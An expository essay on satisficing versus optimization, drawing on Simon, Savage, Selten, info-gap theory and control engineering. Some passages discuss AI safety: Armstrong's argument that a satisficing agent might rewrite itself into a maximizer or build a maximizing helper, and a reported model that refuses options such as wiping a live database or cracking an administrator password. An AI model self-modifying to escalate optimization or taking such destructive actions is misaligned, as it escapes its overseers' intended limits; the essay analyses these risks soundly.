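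Later evidence hasn't settled the dispute. Gelmini and Uberti repeated the original tests with data up to 2023 and found that more methods beat equal weights on individual datasets, but none did so on all of them. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) found that optimizing helps investors with even modest forecasting ability, although Collins doubts that many investors have it. Researchers can also be subject to the optimizer's curse when they select methods and datasets. To avoid this, Bowei Li compared equal weights with 13 methods that others had recommended over them, using many datasets instead of a few. Collins cites a 2018 study by Hsu and colleagues, which suggests that most of the reported advantage of optimized methods disappears after correcting for this selection.

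### Practice and feedback

Returns are a noisy guide to an investment's value, but the noise averages out over time if the investment doesn't change. Other feedback is wrong in the same direction every time. If each observation has a constant bias b and independent noise with variance σ², the average of n observations has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n, which repetition can't reduce below b². An objective that leaves something out creates this kind of bias.

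The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished *kind* learning environments from *wicked* ones. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) explains that feedback is accurate and reliable in a kind environment, and absent or biased in a wicked one. Meteorologists work in a kind environment because they soon find out whether it rained. In Hogarth's most striking example of a wicked environment, retold by Kahneman and Klein, an early 20th-century physician often sensed that particular patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. Many of them did develop it, because he spread the disease by not washing his hands between patients. Each new case made him more confident in his intuition.

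Kahneman and Klein say expert intuition requires an opportunity to learn, which means prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. They cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. All of these people had done their jobs many times, but Shanteau found that the successful groups tended to have more predictable outcomes and better feedback.

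Even good feedback helps only if people use it. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that these assessments had almost no value, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate.

A computer program may be able to learn from an environment too noisy for a person. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 comparisons between human judgement and mechanical prediction, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The mechanical method was better in 63, neither was clearly better in 65, and people were better in only 8. They attribute the programs' advantage to finding weak patterns and applying them consistently. But a program trained on the typhoid doctor's records would probably have learned to trust his predictions, because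 the records were misleading rather than noisy.

The number of useful observations can therefore be far below the number of repetitions, or far above it. A chess player may play only one major final, but has already played thousands of games under the same rules. Kahneman and Klein cite estimates that chess masters learn to recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Fire commanders also learn from fires they have only imagined or discussed. Brooker (2019), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* that people should build kind systems. Someone who controls a task's setting may be able to arrange better feedback, or realistic practice, before the agent has to act.

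### Late, missing and rare outcomes

When results arrive late, an agent can repeat a mistake many times before it learns anything. If a task comes up daily and each result takes a year, the agent will have acted 365 times before it sees the first result. Kahneman and Klein note that financial professionals and intelligence analysts often get good feedback on their short-term judgements but "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on long-term ones. Success with short-term judgements can make them overconfident about their long-term ones.

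An agent that sees only the results of its own choices tends to discover which options it overrated, but not which ones it underrated. For example, a bank that rejects a loan application doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid. Suppose it believes that 30% of applicants in some trade would default, when the true figure is 5%, and so it rejects them all. It will still believe this a million applications later. If it had instead lent to a risky group that it thought was safe, it would soon have learned of its mistake from the defaults.

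The bank could correct this by approving a small random sample of the applications it would normally reject. This is more worthwhile if it expects many similar applications, and safer if each loan is small.

Rare disasters are also hard to learn about from experience. If a method has a 0.3% chance of causing a disaster on each use, it has about a 5% chance of running 1,000 times without one, so a clean record of that length can't confidently rule out that risk. If a disaster would cost $10,000, a 0.3% risk costs $30 per use on average, far more than the $2 that the best warehouse routes save. Even after 10,000 clean uses, the risk could still cost $3 per use. Collins makes a similar point about investors who pick up pennies in front of a steamroller, whose returns look excellent if they are measured before the steamroller reaches them.

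### When other people adapt

Past results can also become misleading because people respond to what the agent does. In what is now called the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that data collected under one government policy may not predict what will happen under another, because people will change their behaviour. For example, unemployment may have been low in the past whenever inflation was unexpectedly high. If a government keeps inflation high on purpose, firms and workers will come to expect it and set prices and wages accordingly, and the benefit to employment will disappear. More data from before the change would make the estimate of the old relationship more precise, but would not show that the relationship was about to end.

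When a share trader exploits a profitable pattern, the trades move prices, and other traders may notice and copy them. If the profit shrinks with each use rather than with time, trading twice as often uses up the opportunity in half the time, and the total number of profitable uses stays the same. By contrast, people don't change the addresses on letters in response to how an automatic mail sorter works, so the sorter's past results remain a good guide however many letters it handles.

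Some jobs include both kinds of task. Kahneman and Klein mention that auditors can be experts on accounts receivable, the money that customers owe a company, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. One likely reason is that people committing fraud try to avoid detection and can learn what auditors look for.

People can still learn from experience when their opponents adapt. Kahneman and Klein, for example, count poker as a game in which players can develop real skill. The rules and the odds of drawing each card stay the same, and a good player can learn a strategy that holds up even if the other players know it. That strategy wins less from weak opponents than one tuned to their habits, but it still works when those habits change. An agent that deals with people who adapt can likewise accept a lower score on past data in return for a method that depends less on people behaving as they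 did before.

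## Satisficing: stopping at good enough

A poker player who gives up some winnings for a strategy that opponents can't exploit settles for less than the highest possible score. *Satisficing* generalizes this into a rule of searching until an option meets a set standard, then stopping. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, described the rule in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) and introduced the term a year later. The hard part is deciding where to set the standard and whether to raise it for recurring tasks.

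### Simon's rule

Simon's main example is someone selling a house who has to accept or reject each offer before seeing the next. The seller regards $15,000 or more as satisfactory and takes the first satisfactory offer. Although $25,000 is better than $16,000, Simon argued that the seller may never have to choose between them, because the two offers may not arrive together.

When an action can have several outcomes, a satisficing agent identifies a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all belong to that set. Suppose Bob counts any legal, affordable journey of under two hours as satisfactory. He could take the taxi, because the journey would still take under two hours if traffic delayed it by 20 minutes, but he couldn't land a helicopter on open land without permission, because that might end in an arrest.

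Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon tried it on two middlegame chess positions, looking for moves that led to clearly won positions. A sequence of sixteen moves from such a position allows about 10²⁴ variations, but he had to examine fewer than 100. So even in a chess final, where there is good reason to search hard, a player may look for a good move rather than the best one.

The rule also works when someone cares about several things that have no common unit. A person comparing jobs can set separate standards for salary, climate and how pleasant the work is, without deciding how much salary a degree of warmth is worth.

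Simon called the standard an *aspiration level*, a term from psychology. In his account it changes with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. Instead of lowering its standard, an agent that finds nothing satisfactory can look for new kinds of option. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could bring either a very large profit or ruin, and they had no way to calculate the probability. They were reluctant to stick to the choices he had given them and tried to invent others that depended less on the unknown event.

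In his 1956 paper, Simon imagined an animal whose only need is food. It wanders until it sees some, eats, and rests until it is hungry again. Whether this is good enough depends on how plentiful food is, how far the animal can see and how long it can go without eating. In a rich enough environment, the animal gains nothing by looking for the best meal.

### Where an informed searcher stops

Economists and statisticians later worked out the best standard for a searcher who knows the distribution of payoffs. Suppose the agent pays a search cost c to examine each option, and the best it has found is worth z. Another draw helps only if it turns up something better. The agent should stop at the z where the expected improvement from one more draw equals its cost:

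E[max(X − z, 0)] = c,

where X is the payoff of the next option. If payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1, the next option beats z with probability 1 − z, and by (1 − z)/2 on average when it does. The expected improvement is therefore (1 − z)²/2, which gives

z = 1 − √(2c).

If the agent will use what it finds n times, amortization reduces the cost of a draw to c/n per use, and the standard becomes

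z = 1 − √(2c/n).

The search takes 1/(1 − z) draws on average. With c = 0.08:

| Uses | Standard | Expected draws | Optimization pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 bits |
| 100 | 0.96 | 25 | 4.6 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.996 | 250 | 8.0 bits |

If the agent will use the option once, the accepted option is worth 0.8 on average and searching subtracts 0.2, so the agent nets 0.6, the same as its standard. The two are always equal because the agent should accept any option worth more than it can expect to net by continuing to search, so it sets its standard at that amount.

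In an appendix, Simon reached the same result for the house. The best acceptance price today is the amount the seller would get, on average, by refusing today's offers. Suppose the best offer each day is equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller has to accept the best offer on the last day. The acceptance price should be $15,000 on the second-to-last day and $16,250 the day before that. It should be higher when the seller has more days left.

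The last column of the table assumes that the options are drawn from the base distribution. Taking the first option above z is then the same as picking at random from the top 1 − z of ordinary actions, as a quantilizer does with an accepted fraction of q = √(2c/n). Quadrupling the number of uses, n, halves q, which adds one bit of pressure.

How much the search should grow with the number of uses depends on the distribution of payoffs. If payoffs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, very good options are rare but there is no upper limit. The standard is then ln(n/c), and the expected number of draws is n/c. With the same search cost, going from one use to 100 raises the expected number of draws from 12.5 to 1,250, compared with an increase from 2.5 to 25 in the uniform case. At 100 uses, a searcher who doesn't know which distribution it faces could misjudge the right amount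 of search by a factor of 50.

### Is satisficing just optimization with costs?

The formula suggests that satisficing is ordinary optimization that also accounts for the resources used in searching. If so, the standard for "good enough" should be higher for tasks that are repeated more often, as the rule under examination requires.

Simon disagreed. He wrote that "the behaving organism does not in general know these costs", and that it also lacks a way to weigh one kind of payoff against another. To calculate the best acceptance price, the house seller would need almost complete knowledge of the offers that might come on every later day. Simon's seller starts with a high price, watches the offers, and adjusts the price until one is acceptable, without calculating any probabilities.

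Economists and psychologists have developed both interpretations, mostly in separate literatures. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) review more than 60 years of this work and argue that each suits a different kind of problem. Under *risk*, the agent knows every option, every possible outcome and all the probabilities, so optimization sets the benchmark and satisficing usually does worse. Under *uncertainty*, the agent can't list everything that might happen, as in the statistician Leonard Savage's example of planning a picnic. No one can calculate the best choice in such a case, and Artinger and colleagues argue that satisficing can outperform more complex strategies. They write as defenders of *ecological rationality*, which judges a strategy by how well it performs in a particular environment, not by whether it follows from axioms.

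Savage also doubted that decision theory could account for the cost of thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory requires people to act on everything that follows logically from what they know, so this person would have to compute the digit even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that any attempt to allow for the cost would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

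The disagreement matters for novel tasks. If satisficing is optimization with costs, novelty alone is no reason to lower the standard, because the formula contains only the search cost and the number of uses. If the cost of computation falls a thousandfold, taking c from 0.08 to 0.00008, the standard for a single use rises from 0.6 to 0.987, and the agent examines 79 options on average. But the formula also assumes that the agent knows the distribution of payoffs, and in a national emergency it doesn't.

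Guessing the distribution can lead an agent to set its standard too high or too low. Suppose an agent is used to payoffs between 0 and 1 and sets its usual standard of 0.6. If payoffs in the new task only go up to 0.5, it will never find an acceptable option and will keep searching at a loss. If they go up to 10, it will accept the first option 94% of the time and net about 5.2 on average, while an agent that knew the distribution would net 8.7.

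Simon's adjustable standard prevents the endless search, but the agent may still gain little. If it lowers its standard by 0.1 after each rejection, then in the poor environment it stops after about 4.5 draws on average and nets 0.01, whereas an informed searcher would net 0.22. The adjustment doesn't help in the rich environment, where the agent usually stops before it learns that its standard was too low. Starting with a high standard, as Simon's seller does, makes this less likely but lengthens the search when options are poor.

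An agent that doesn't know the true distribution can assign probabilities to several possible distributions and update them as it searches. This is a good approach if the true distribution is among them. Artinger and colleagues call this situation *ambiguity* and distinguish it from *uncertainty*, in which the agent may have left out the possibility that matters.

When the same problem keeps recurring, the two interpretations can lead to the same choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case Based Optimization*, studied a decision maker who has no probabilities, only a memory of past cases and an aspiration level. The decision maker assumes an untried action would just meet the aspiration level, and so tries new actions when familiar ones fall short. If the aspiration level follows the best average result so far but is occasionally raised, the decision maker eventually chooses the action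 with the highest expected payoff almost all the time. Repetition therefore justifies a higher standard even for an agent that never knew the distribution. But the standard rises because of results the agent has already seen, and a forecast of many future uses can't replace them.

### Standards for several goals

Reinhard Selten, a game theorist, and Heinz Sauermann developed Simon's idea into *aspiration adaptation theory* in 1962. *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Selten, 1996) presented it formally in English. The theory describes an agent with several goals, such as profit and market share, that it can't trade off against each other at any fixed rate. The agent sets an aspiration level for each goal on a scale of discrete steps. Its *urgency order* determines which goal it tries to improve first, and its *retreat variable* is the goal for which it lowers its aspiration when it can't meet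 them all.

Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, explains the procedure with two goals. If the current aspirations are feasible, the agent tries to raise the most urgent one by a step, and if it can't, it tries the next. If the aspirations are not feasible, it lowers the retreat variable one step at a time until they are, then tries to move up again. It stops when the aspirations are feasible and it can't raise any of them, without comparing other combinations that might suit it better.

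People seem to behave roughly like this. In the experiments reported in *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited* (Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch, 2012), participants knew only qualitative facts about their task, such as which variables influenced which. In one version Selten describes, they ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods and chose their own goals. They pursued more than one goal in 92% of periods, and usually changed one aspiration level at a time. Those who kept track of profit, product quality and brand awareness together tended to earn more. The most successful earned over 94% of the highest possible profit.

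Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, found similar behaviour in problems where the best answer could be calculated. Nearly 70 people described how they would solve two simple optimization problems, and nearly 100 others wrote programs to solve them. The researchers also studied negotiations among people and between people and automated agents. The great majority of people and programs used key elements of aspiration adaptation theory. This is evidence about what people do, and a programmer may satisfice simply because it is easier.

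Another of Selten's experiments bears more directly on repetition. Participants ran a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises, and they knew they would almost certainly meet at least one. They could learn from normal periods how often borrowers defaulted in normal times, but not how often they would default in a crisis. Some participants only chose their investments, and they took more and more risk as the quiet periods went by. Others also had to set explicit goals, which could include the highest default rates the institution should be able to survive. Their exposure to risk stayed steadier. Selten's explanation is that setting a survival goal made them notice that they had learned nothing new about crises.

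An agent that lowers its aspiration level whenever its options are poor will eventually accept something, however bad. In an emergency, it may therefore need some standards that it never lowers. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) adds such floors to Selten's theory. The paper's small AI model, Bartleby-1.2, chooses among actions that another AI system proposes. It can lower its aspirations for a goal only as far as the floor, and it rejects all the proposed actions if each falls below at least one floor. For example, it should refuse to choose between wiping a live database to free disk space and cracking the administrator's password.

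Bartleby-1.2 rejected all the options in each of 80 traps of this kind, while a model that had to pick an option never refused. But a model given "none of these" as an extra option did as well as Bartleby-1.2, so the refusals didn't require Selten's theory. The theory seemed to help more when the operator's priorities changed. Bartleby-1.2 then responded correctly in 47 of 48 pairs of cases (98%), compared with 73% for a similar model that read the priorities in its prompt. When the floors changed, Bartleby-1.2 got only half the pairs right, and the prompted model got a quarter. On a separate set of 200 cases, the prompted model scored 85.5% overall and Bartleby-1.2 scored 81.5%. These results strongly support letting an agent refuse every option, but they give weaker support for this particular way of choosing among the rest.

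### Robust satisficing

Simon's students looked for options that depended less on an event they couldn't predict. *Robust satisficing* turns this into a procedure. It comes from info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed for problems in which the agent has an estimate but no reliable probabilities for its errors. The agent sets a minimum acceptable payoff, r, and asks how wrong its estimate could be before each option might fall below r. It then picks the option that can tolerate the largest error. The robustness of an action a is

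α̂(a, r) = the largest α for which a yields at least r in every case within α of the estimate.

Suppose a warehouse operator expects a new routing method to save $2.00 a trip and a familiar one to save $1.50. The operator thinks each unit of error could reduce the new method's saving by $1.00 and the familiar method's by $0.40. If the operator needs to save at least $1.00 a trip, the new method can tolerate 1 unit of error and the familiar one 1.25, so the familiar method is better. If the operator needs at least $1.40, the new method can tolerate 0.6 units and the familiar one 0.25, so the new method is better. Raising the required saving therefore leads the operator to choose the new method, which has less evidence behind it.

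Barry Schwartz, Yakov Ben-Haim and Clifford Dacso argued in 2011 that robust satisficing is a standard for rational choice in its own right. A student choosing a college, for example, can't assign meaningful probabilities to how life at each one will turn out. They suggest that the student decide what would be good enough, then pick the college that would still provide it under the widest range of bad circumstances. Easier search or better reasoning wouldn't make this advice obsolete, because the problem is a lack of knowledge about the world. This still involves optimization, since the student maximizes robustness.

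The main criticism, made by the operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich, is that the method measures robustness outwards from the agent's best estimate, which may be far from the truth when uncertainty is severe. An option can be safe against every moderate error in the estimate and still fail badly in the agent's actual situation. Sniedovich also argued that the method is a form of maximin, a much older rule that compares options by their worst cases, applied to cases near the estimate.

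The choice also depends on the assumed size of each unit of error. If the familiar method's saving could fall by $0.60 per unit instead of $0.40, its robustness at the $1.00 standard drops from 1.25 to 0.83, and the new method becomes more robust. The operator can estimate these figures from records of past forecasts, but a novel task has no such records. Comparing robustness is therefore least reliable where its supporters recommend it most strongly.

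### Would a satisficer become a maximizer?

Satisficing also appeals in AI safety because an agent that stops at good enough might never reach Bob's skydiving plan. Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that satisficing offers little protection if the agent can modify itself.

Armstrong's satisficer only needs its expected utility to reach a target. If each paperclip is worth one unit and the target is nine, it can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximizer with the same utility function would achieve at least as much expected utility, because it always takes the action with the highest expected utility. So if the satisficer has a complicated plan that meets its target, it could also meet the target by turning itself into a maximizer. For an agent that can easily rewrite its own code, that may be simpler than carrying out the plan itself. Armstrong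 concluded that people should expect satisficers to be as dangerous as maximizers unless something specifically prevents this.

Commenters objected that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change. The argument shows that the agent would find becoming a maximizer acceptable, which is weaker than showing that it would want to become one. One commenter then described a case in which a satisficer would want to change. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. She knows she would accept the nine, because nine is good enough, so her expected total is 8.5. She can meet her target only by first making herself a maximizer, because she will then hold out for ten, which raises her expected total to nine.

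If Sally could choose a complete strategy in advance and stick to it, she would decide to refuse the nine and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. Armstrong took this as further support, since such a satisficer would often behave like a maximizer anyway. But another commenter pointed out that when several strategies meet the target, she could still use whatever rule she had for choosing among them.

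Much of the remaining disagreement was about what a satisficer is. Armstrong's target applies to expected utility, so one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips would meet it. An agent could instead count only the first nine paperclips and maximize the expected number of those. It would choose a reliable nine over that gamble, but it would still be a maximizer, with a reason to keep checking that it had nine. Another commenter proposed an agent that wants its expected number of paperclips to be between 8 and 11, which would give it a reason not to become an ordinary paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot that range.

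Changing the target doesn't solve every version of the problem. A satisficer might build a separate maximizer to gather resources, and that maximizer might keep going after the satisficer has enough. Whether the satisficer would avoid this depends on whether its standard for "good enough" covers what the maximizer does afterwards.

### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has worked with others on agents that aim for a range instead of maximizing a quantity. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for doing this with several measures at once. The user specifies an *aspiration set*, the set of all acceptable combinations of expected totals. For example, an agent might have to buy ten apples or oranges, in any mixture,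 for at most €1 each. Buying an eleventh orange would take it outside the set. A user can also ask for a probability of success between, say, 90% and 95%, so that the agent has no reason to push it towards certainty.

The algorithm needs a model of the environment with known probabilities, in which the agent can never return to an earlier state. With d measures, it first finds d + 1 *reference policies*, complete ways of behaving whose expected results surround an acceptable point. By mixing these, the agent can always get back to its aspiration. At each step it then:

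1. picks one candidate action freely, by any method the designer likes, and others that lead towards the results of the reference policies;
2. works out a new aspiration for each candidate, as close as possible to the current one but achievable after that action;
3. chooses at random among the candidates, with probabilities that keep the overall expectation inside the aspiration set and make the freely chosen action as likely as possible;
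4. updates its aspiration to fit the state it reaches, and repeats.

Keeping the expected result on target is fairly simple with one measure. Suppose a delivery agent should deliver an expected 60 parcels. It freely picks an action after which it can expect to deliver between 70 and 100, which is too many. To compensate, it finds a second action after which it can expect to deliver between 0 and 50. It takes each action with probability one half, then aims for 70 parcels after the first or 50 after the second, so the expected total is still 60.

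Dima and colleagues proved that the algorithm fulfils any achievable aspiration. Preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions in the model, and the time per step grows only polynomially with the number of measures. They couldn't prove how long it takes to find the reference policies, but in experiments on random environments the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of measures. For a single measure, preliminary experiments suggest an agent can learn the policies by trial and error without a complete model.

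The guarantee is about averages, so it is more useful for repeated tasks. The delivery agent aims for either 50 or 70 parcels. Over a thousand days the variation averages out, provided the days are independent, but someone who needs 60 parcels on one particular day may be disappointed. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that reduce the variation, but the basic guarantee doesn't require this.

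In reply to Armstrong, the design removes the simplest reason for an agent to make itself a maximizer, because getting more is no longer always acceptable. It doesn't rule out every dangerous action. In the first step, where the choice is free, the agent could in principle choose to build a maximizing helper if it could still meet its aspiration afterwards. Dima and colleagues point out that a randomly chosen action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way, but that depends on the available actions, many of which may be things no ordinary person would do.

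They therefore propose additional safety criteria for the free choice. One discourages the agent from entering states where it could make the future very unpredictable, whether deliberately or through a fault. Another penalizes departure from a default policy, which the agent might learn by watching people do similar tasks. This penalty can limit optimization pressure directly, even when the aspiration set leaves out something important. If Alice had asked only for an expected journey of 55 to 95 minutes, both the taxi and the illegal helicopter landing would have met her aspiration, but a penalty for departing from what assistants usually do would favour the taxi.

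## What makes an environment controlled

The range-seeking agents that Heitzig and others designed need a model of their environment with known probabilities. A warehouse operator can supply a close approximation, but a government in the first weeks of an unknown epidemic can't. The rule under examination treats this as a difference in how much people control the setting. But control has at least five parts, and a setting can have some without the others.

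### The parts of control

A setting has a *closed set of options* if the agent can choose only from a list that someone has already considered. If Alice's firm gives Bob a booking tool that offers only taxis and trains, he won't find the skydiving plan no matter how long he searches. A closed list can also limit optimization pressure. If assistants normally take the taxi half the time, choosing it takes at most 1 bit of optimization, however long Bob spends deciding.

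*Stable dynamics* mean that an action will have the same effects tomorrow as it had yesterday. Without them, a method stops working sooner and old observations become misleading.

*Prompt feedback* means that the agent soon finds out how well its choice turned out. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes a case without it. In the 1930s, Milwaukee's school board and public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. Their heads seemed to agree on what the playgrounds were for, but they kept arguing about how to divide money between maintenance and supervising children's play. Economics textbooks advised dividing it so that an extra dollar would do equal good in either use, but the two heads had no way to measure the good that a dollar did. One judged playgrounds as green spaces in a gray city, and the other as places where children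 could play together with adult help. Simon found that wherever people can't connect their actions to their overall goals, they fall back on narrower goals that they can observe, which are proxy objectives.

A setting is also easier to control if it has *no adapting opponents*. In a chess final the opponent adapts but can only make legal moves, so a player can look for a move that is good against every reply. A share trader can't do this, because they can't list the possible replies.

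The last part is a *limit on damage*. A bad warehouse route wastes a few minutes. Power grid operators have known options, well-understood physics and instant readings, but no such limit. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, point out that grids withstand most disturbances, yet a small event can set off cascading failures that cost billions of dollars.

| | Closed options | Stable dynamics | Prompt feedback | No adapting opponent | Limit on damage |
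|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse routing | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess final | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Power grid | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Share trading | Mostly | No | Fast but noisy | No | No |
| Unknown epidemic | No | No | No | Partly | No |

Unlike other features of a controlled environment, a limit on damage still helps when the agent has misunderstood its situation. Suppose a method fails once in 100 uses and each failure costs $10,000, for an average of $100 per use. Capping the cost of a failure at $10 lowers the average to 10 cents. To get the same average without the cap, the method would have to fail only once in 100,000 uses. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 uses without a failure, while an engineer may be able to check the cap in an afternoon.

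### Changing the world or changing the description

Warehouse operators make a simple model of the building nearly true by bolting down the shelves, putting a barcode on every item and keeping the public out. Someone could also optimize a route through a street market using a simple model with fixed stalls and no crowds. The two calculations might be identical, but only the warehouse route would work as planned.

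Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, explains why people need simplified descriptions. He contrasts "Look before you leap", which recommends considering everything that might happen and choosing a complete plan in advance, with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", which recommends leaving decisions until they arise. His theory of rational choice follows the first proverb, but he thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply it to a whole life, and beyond anyone's power to apply it even to a picnic or a game of chess. People can apply it only to what he called a *small world*, a problem they have cut down until they can consider every possibility.

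Savage makes a world smaller by ignoring distinctions. If each of a dozen eggs may be good or rotten, there are 4,096 possible states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg needs two, each covering 2,048 states of the larger world. This does no harm as long as the ignored distinctions don't matter. Savage couldn't give criteria for choosing a small world, and believed the choice might depend on judgement and experience. Repeating a task many times therefore also gives people a chance to find out which distinctions matter, which they would have to guess in a new task.

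Savage's best-known example also shows the difference between describing a situation and changing it. A man making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, beside it. He can break the sixth egg into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer first. If he uses the bowl and the egg is rotten, he loses all five good eggs. If he uses the saucer, the worst result is a five-egg omelet and a saucer to wash.

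To decide whether to break the egg into the bowl, the man needs to know how likely it is to be rotten and whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet. Savage handles doubt about the second question by using four states instead of two, which works once the man has thought to ask that question. If he breaks the egg into a saucer first, he hardly needs to know either answer, because he gets feedback before he commits himself and a rotten egg does less damage.

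People can easily mistake a simplified description of an environment for an engineered setting. For example, a developer may describe a test environment as sealed when it is still connected to the internet. The description makes the agent's behaviour easier to analyse but does not contain it.

### Optimum answers and satisfactory ones

Operations research grew out of military planning in the Second World War, and its methods had to produce recommendations from whatever data and computers were available. Simon described two ways of doing this. Analysts can simplify the problem until they can compute the best answer, or keep more of the real problem and settle for a good enough answer. He regarded both as satisficing, because the best answer to a simplified problem is at most a satisfactory answer to the real one. He said that "neither approach, in general, dominates the other."

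Simon's example comes from his own work with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth. A factory faces fluctuating demand. It can keep changing its output and workforce, or produce at a steady rate and hold stock, and both are expensive. The computers of the time usually couldn't find the best plan for many months ahead. The four researchers made the problem easy by assuming that every cost was quadratic, meaning that it rises with the square of a quantity.

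A version with a single month shows why. Let x be this month's output, x₀ last month's output, I the stock at the start and D the demand. Suppose the cost is

a(x − x₀)² + b(I + x − D)²,

where a is the penalty for changing output and b is the penalty for ending the month with either unsold stock or unfilled orders. Setting the derivative of the expected cost to zero gives

x = [a·x₀ + b(E[D] − I)] / (a + b).

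The best output is a weighted average of last month's output and the amount the factory expects to need. If the factory made 100 units last month, has 10 in stock and expects to sell 150, it needs 140 and, with equal penalties, should make 120. The rule is linear, so a manager could work it out by hand. It also uses only the average forecast, so greater uncertainty about demand raises the month's cost but doesn't change the best output. Simon reports the same two properties for the full problem.

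The simplification can increase losses, because a quadratic cost makes 20 unsold units as bad as 20 missed sales. Suppose a shop loses $1 on each unsold unit and $9 on each missed sale, and demand is normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The shop should stock about 126 units, and its losses will average $35. If it minimizes a quadratic cost instead, it will stock 100 units and lose $80 on average. The shop could correct this by adding a buffer of 26 units, but it would need the more realistic analysis to calculate that number.

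A more realistic model can do worse than a simple one because it usually requires more estimates. Investors who tried to estimate 25 expected returns often did no better than those who divided their money equally. As people control an environment and make it more regular, the simplified problem gets closer to the real one, and finding its exact optimum becomes more useful.

### How much precision is worth

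Simon also mentions some agreement that American firms had significantly reduced their stocks by using formal rules for when and how much to reorder. The classic rule for how much to reorder is the *economic order quantity*, which the engineer Ford Harris published in 1913.

Suppose a warehouse sells D boxes a year at a steady rate. Each order costs K to place, whatever its size, and keeping a box for a year costs h. If the warehouse orders Q boxes at a time, it places D/Q orders a year and has Q/2 boxes in stock on average. The yearly cost is

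KD/Q + hQ/2,

which is lowest at

Q* = √(2KD/h).

With 10,000 boxes a year, $50 per order and $1 to keep a box for a year, the best order is 1,000 boxes. The warehouse then spends $500 on ordering and $500 on storage. If it orders some other quantity, its cost relative to the minimum is

½(Q/Q* + Q*/Q).

| Order size | Yearly cost | Above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $1,250 | 25% |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | 0% |
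| 1,050 | $1,001 | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | $1,083 | 8% |
| 2,000 | $1,250 | 25% |

A manager who spends a week correcting the order from 1,050 boxes to 1,000 saves the warehouse about a dollar a year. Mistakes in the data matter even less than mistakes in the order, because the formula for the order size takes a square root. If the manager thinks demand is twice what it really is, the order will be 41% too large, but the cost will be only 6% too high.

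Many other optima are flat in this way. At the top of a smooth curve the slope is zero, so the loss from a small error grows with the square of the error. An agent that halves its error therefore recovers three quarters of the loss. The remaining gain shrinks as the agent gets closer to the optimum, even in a setting as predictable as a stockroom. The rule should therefore be that control permits more optimization pressure, though the extra pressure is not always worthwhile.

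At other optima, a small error in one direction causes a large loss. If Alice has to catch the last train of the day, the plan that wastes the least time gets her to the platform just before the doors close, and if she is a minute late, she can't make the journey that day.

### When tuned systems break

In 1978, the engineer John Doyle showed that an optimal design can be very close to failure without appearing to be. He studied the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) controller, a standard method for keeping a machine on target using noisy measurements. It assumes that the machine responds linearly, the penalties are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian, or normally distributed. As in Simon's factory, these assumptions make the best rule linear and easy to compute.

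Engineers already knew that the optimal controller has a guaranteed *stability margin* if it can observe the machine's state exactly, which means the machine can respond somewhat differently from the model without going out of control. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) reports that an LQG controller, which has to estimate the state from its measurements, has no guaranteed margin.

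Doyle proved this with one simple system. Let m be the real strength of the controller's actions divided by the strength that the model assumes, so that m = 1 if the model is right. The system goes out of control if

m > 1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

Here σ is the intensity of the random disturbances, and q is how heavily the designer penalizes errors compared with the effort of correcting them. If both are 1, the system fails when the actions are 5.6% stronger than assumed. That threshold falls to 0.7% if both are 100 and to 0.01% if both are 10,000. As the designer penalizes errors more heavily, a smaller error in the model is enough to make the system fail.

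The example shows only that an LQG controller can be fragile. Doyle concluded that engineers have to test the margin of each design. He also suggested giving up some optimality by designing the estimator for more noise than the system has.

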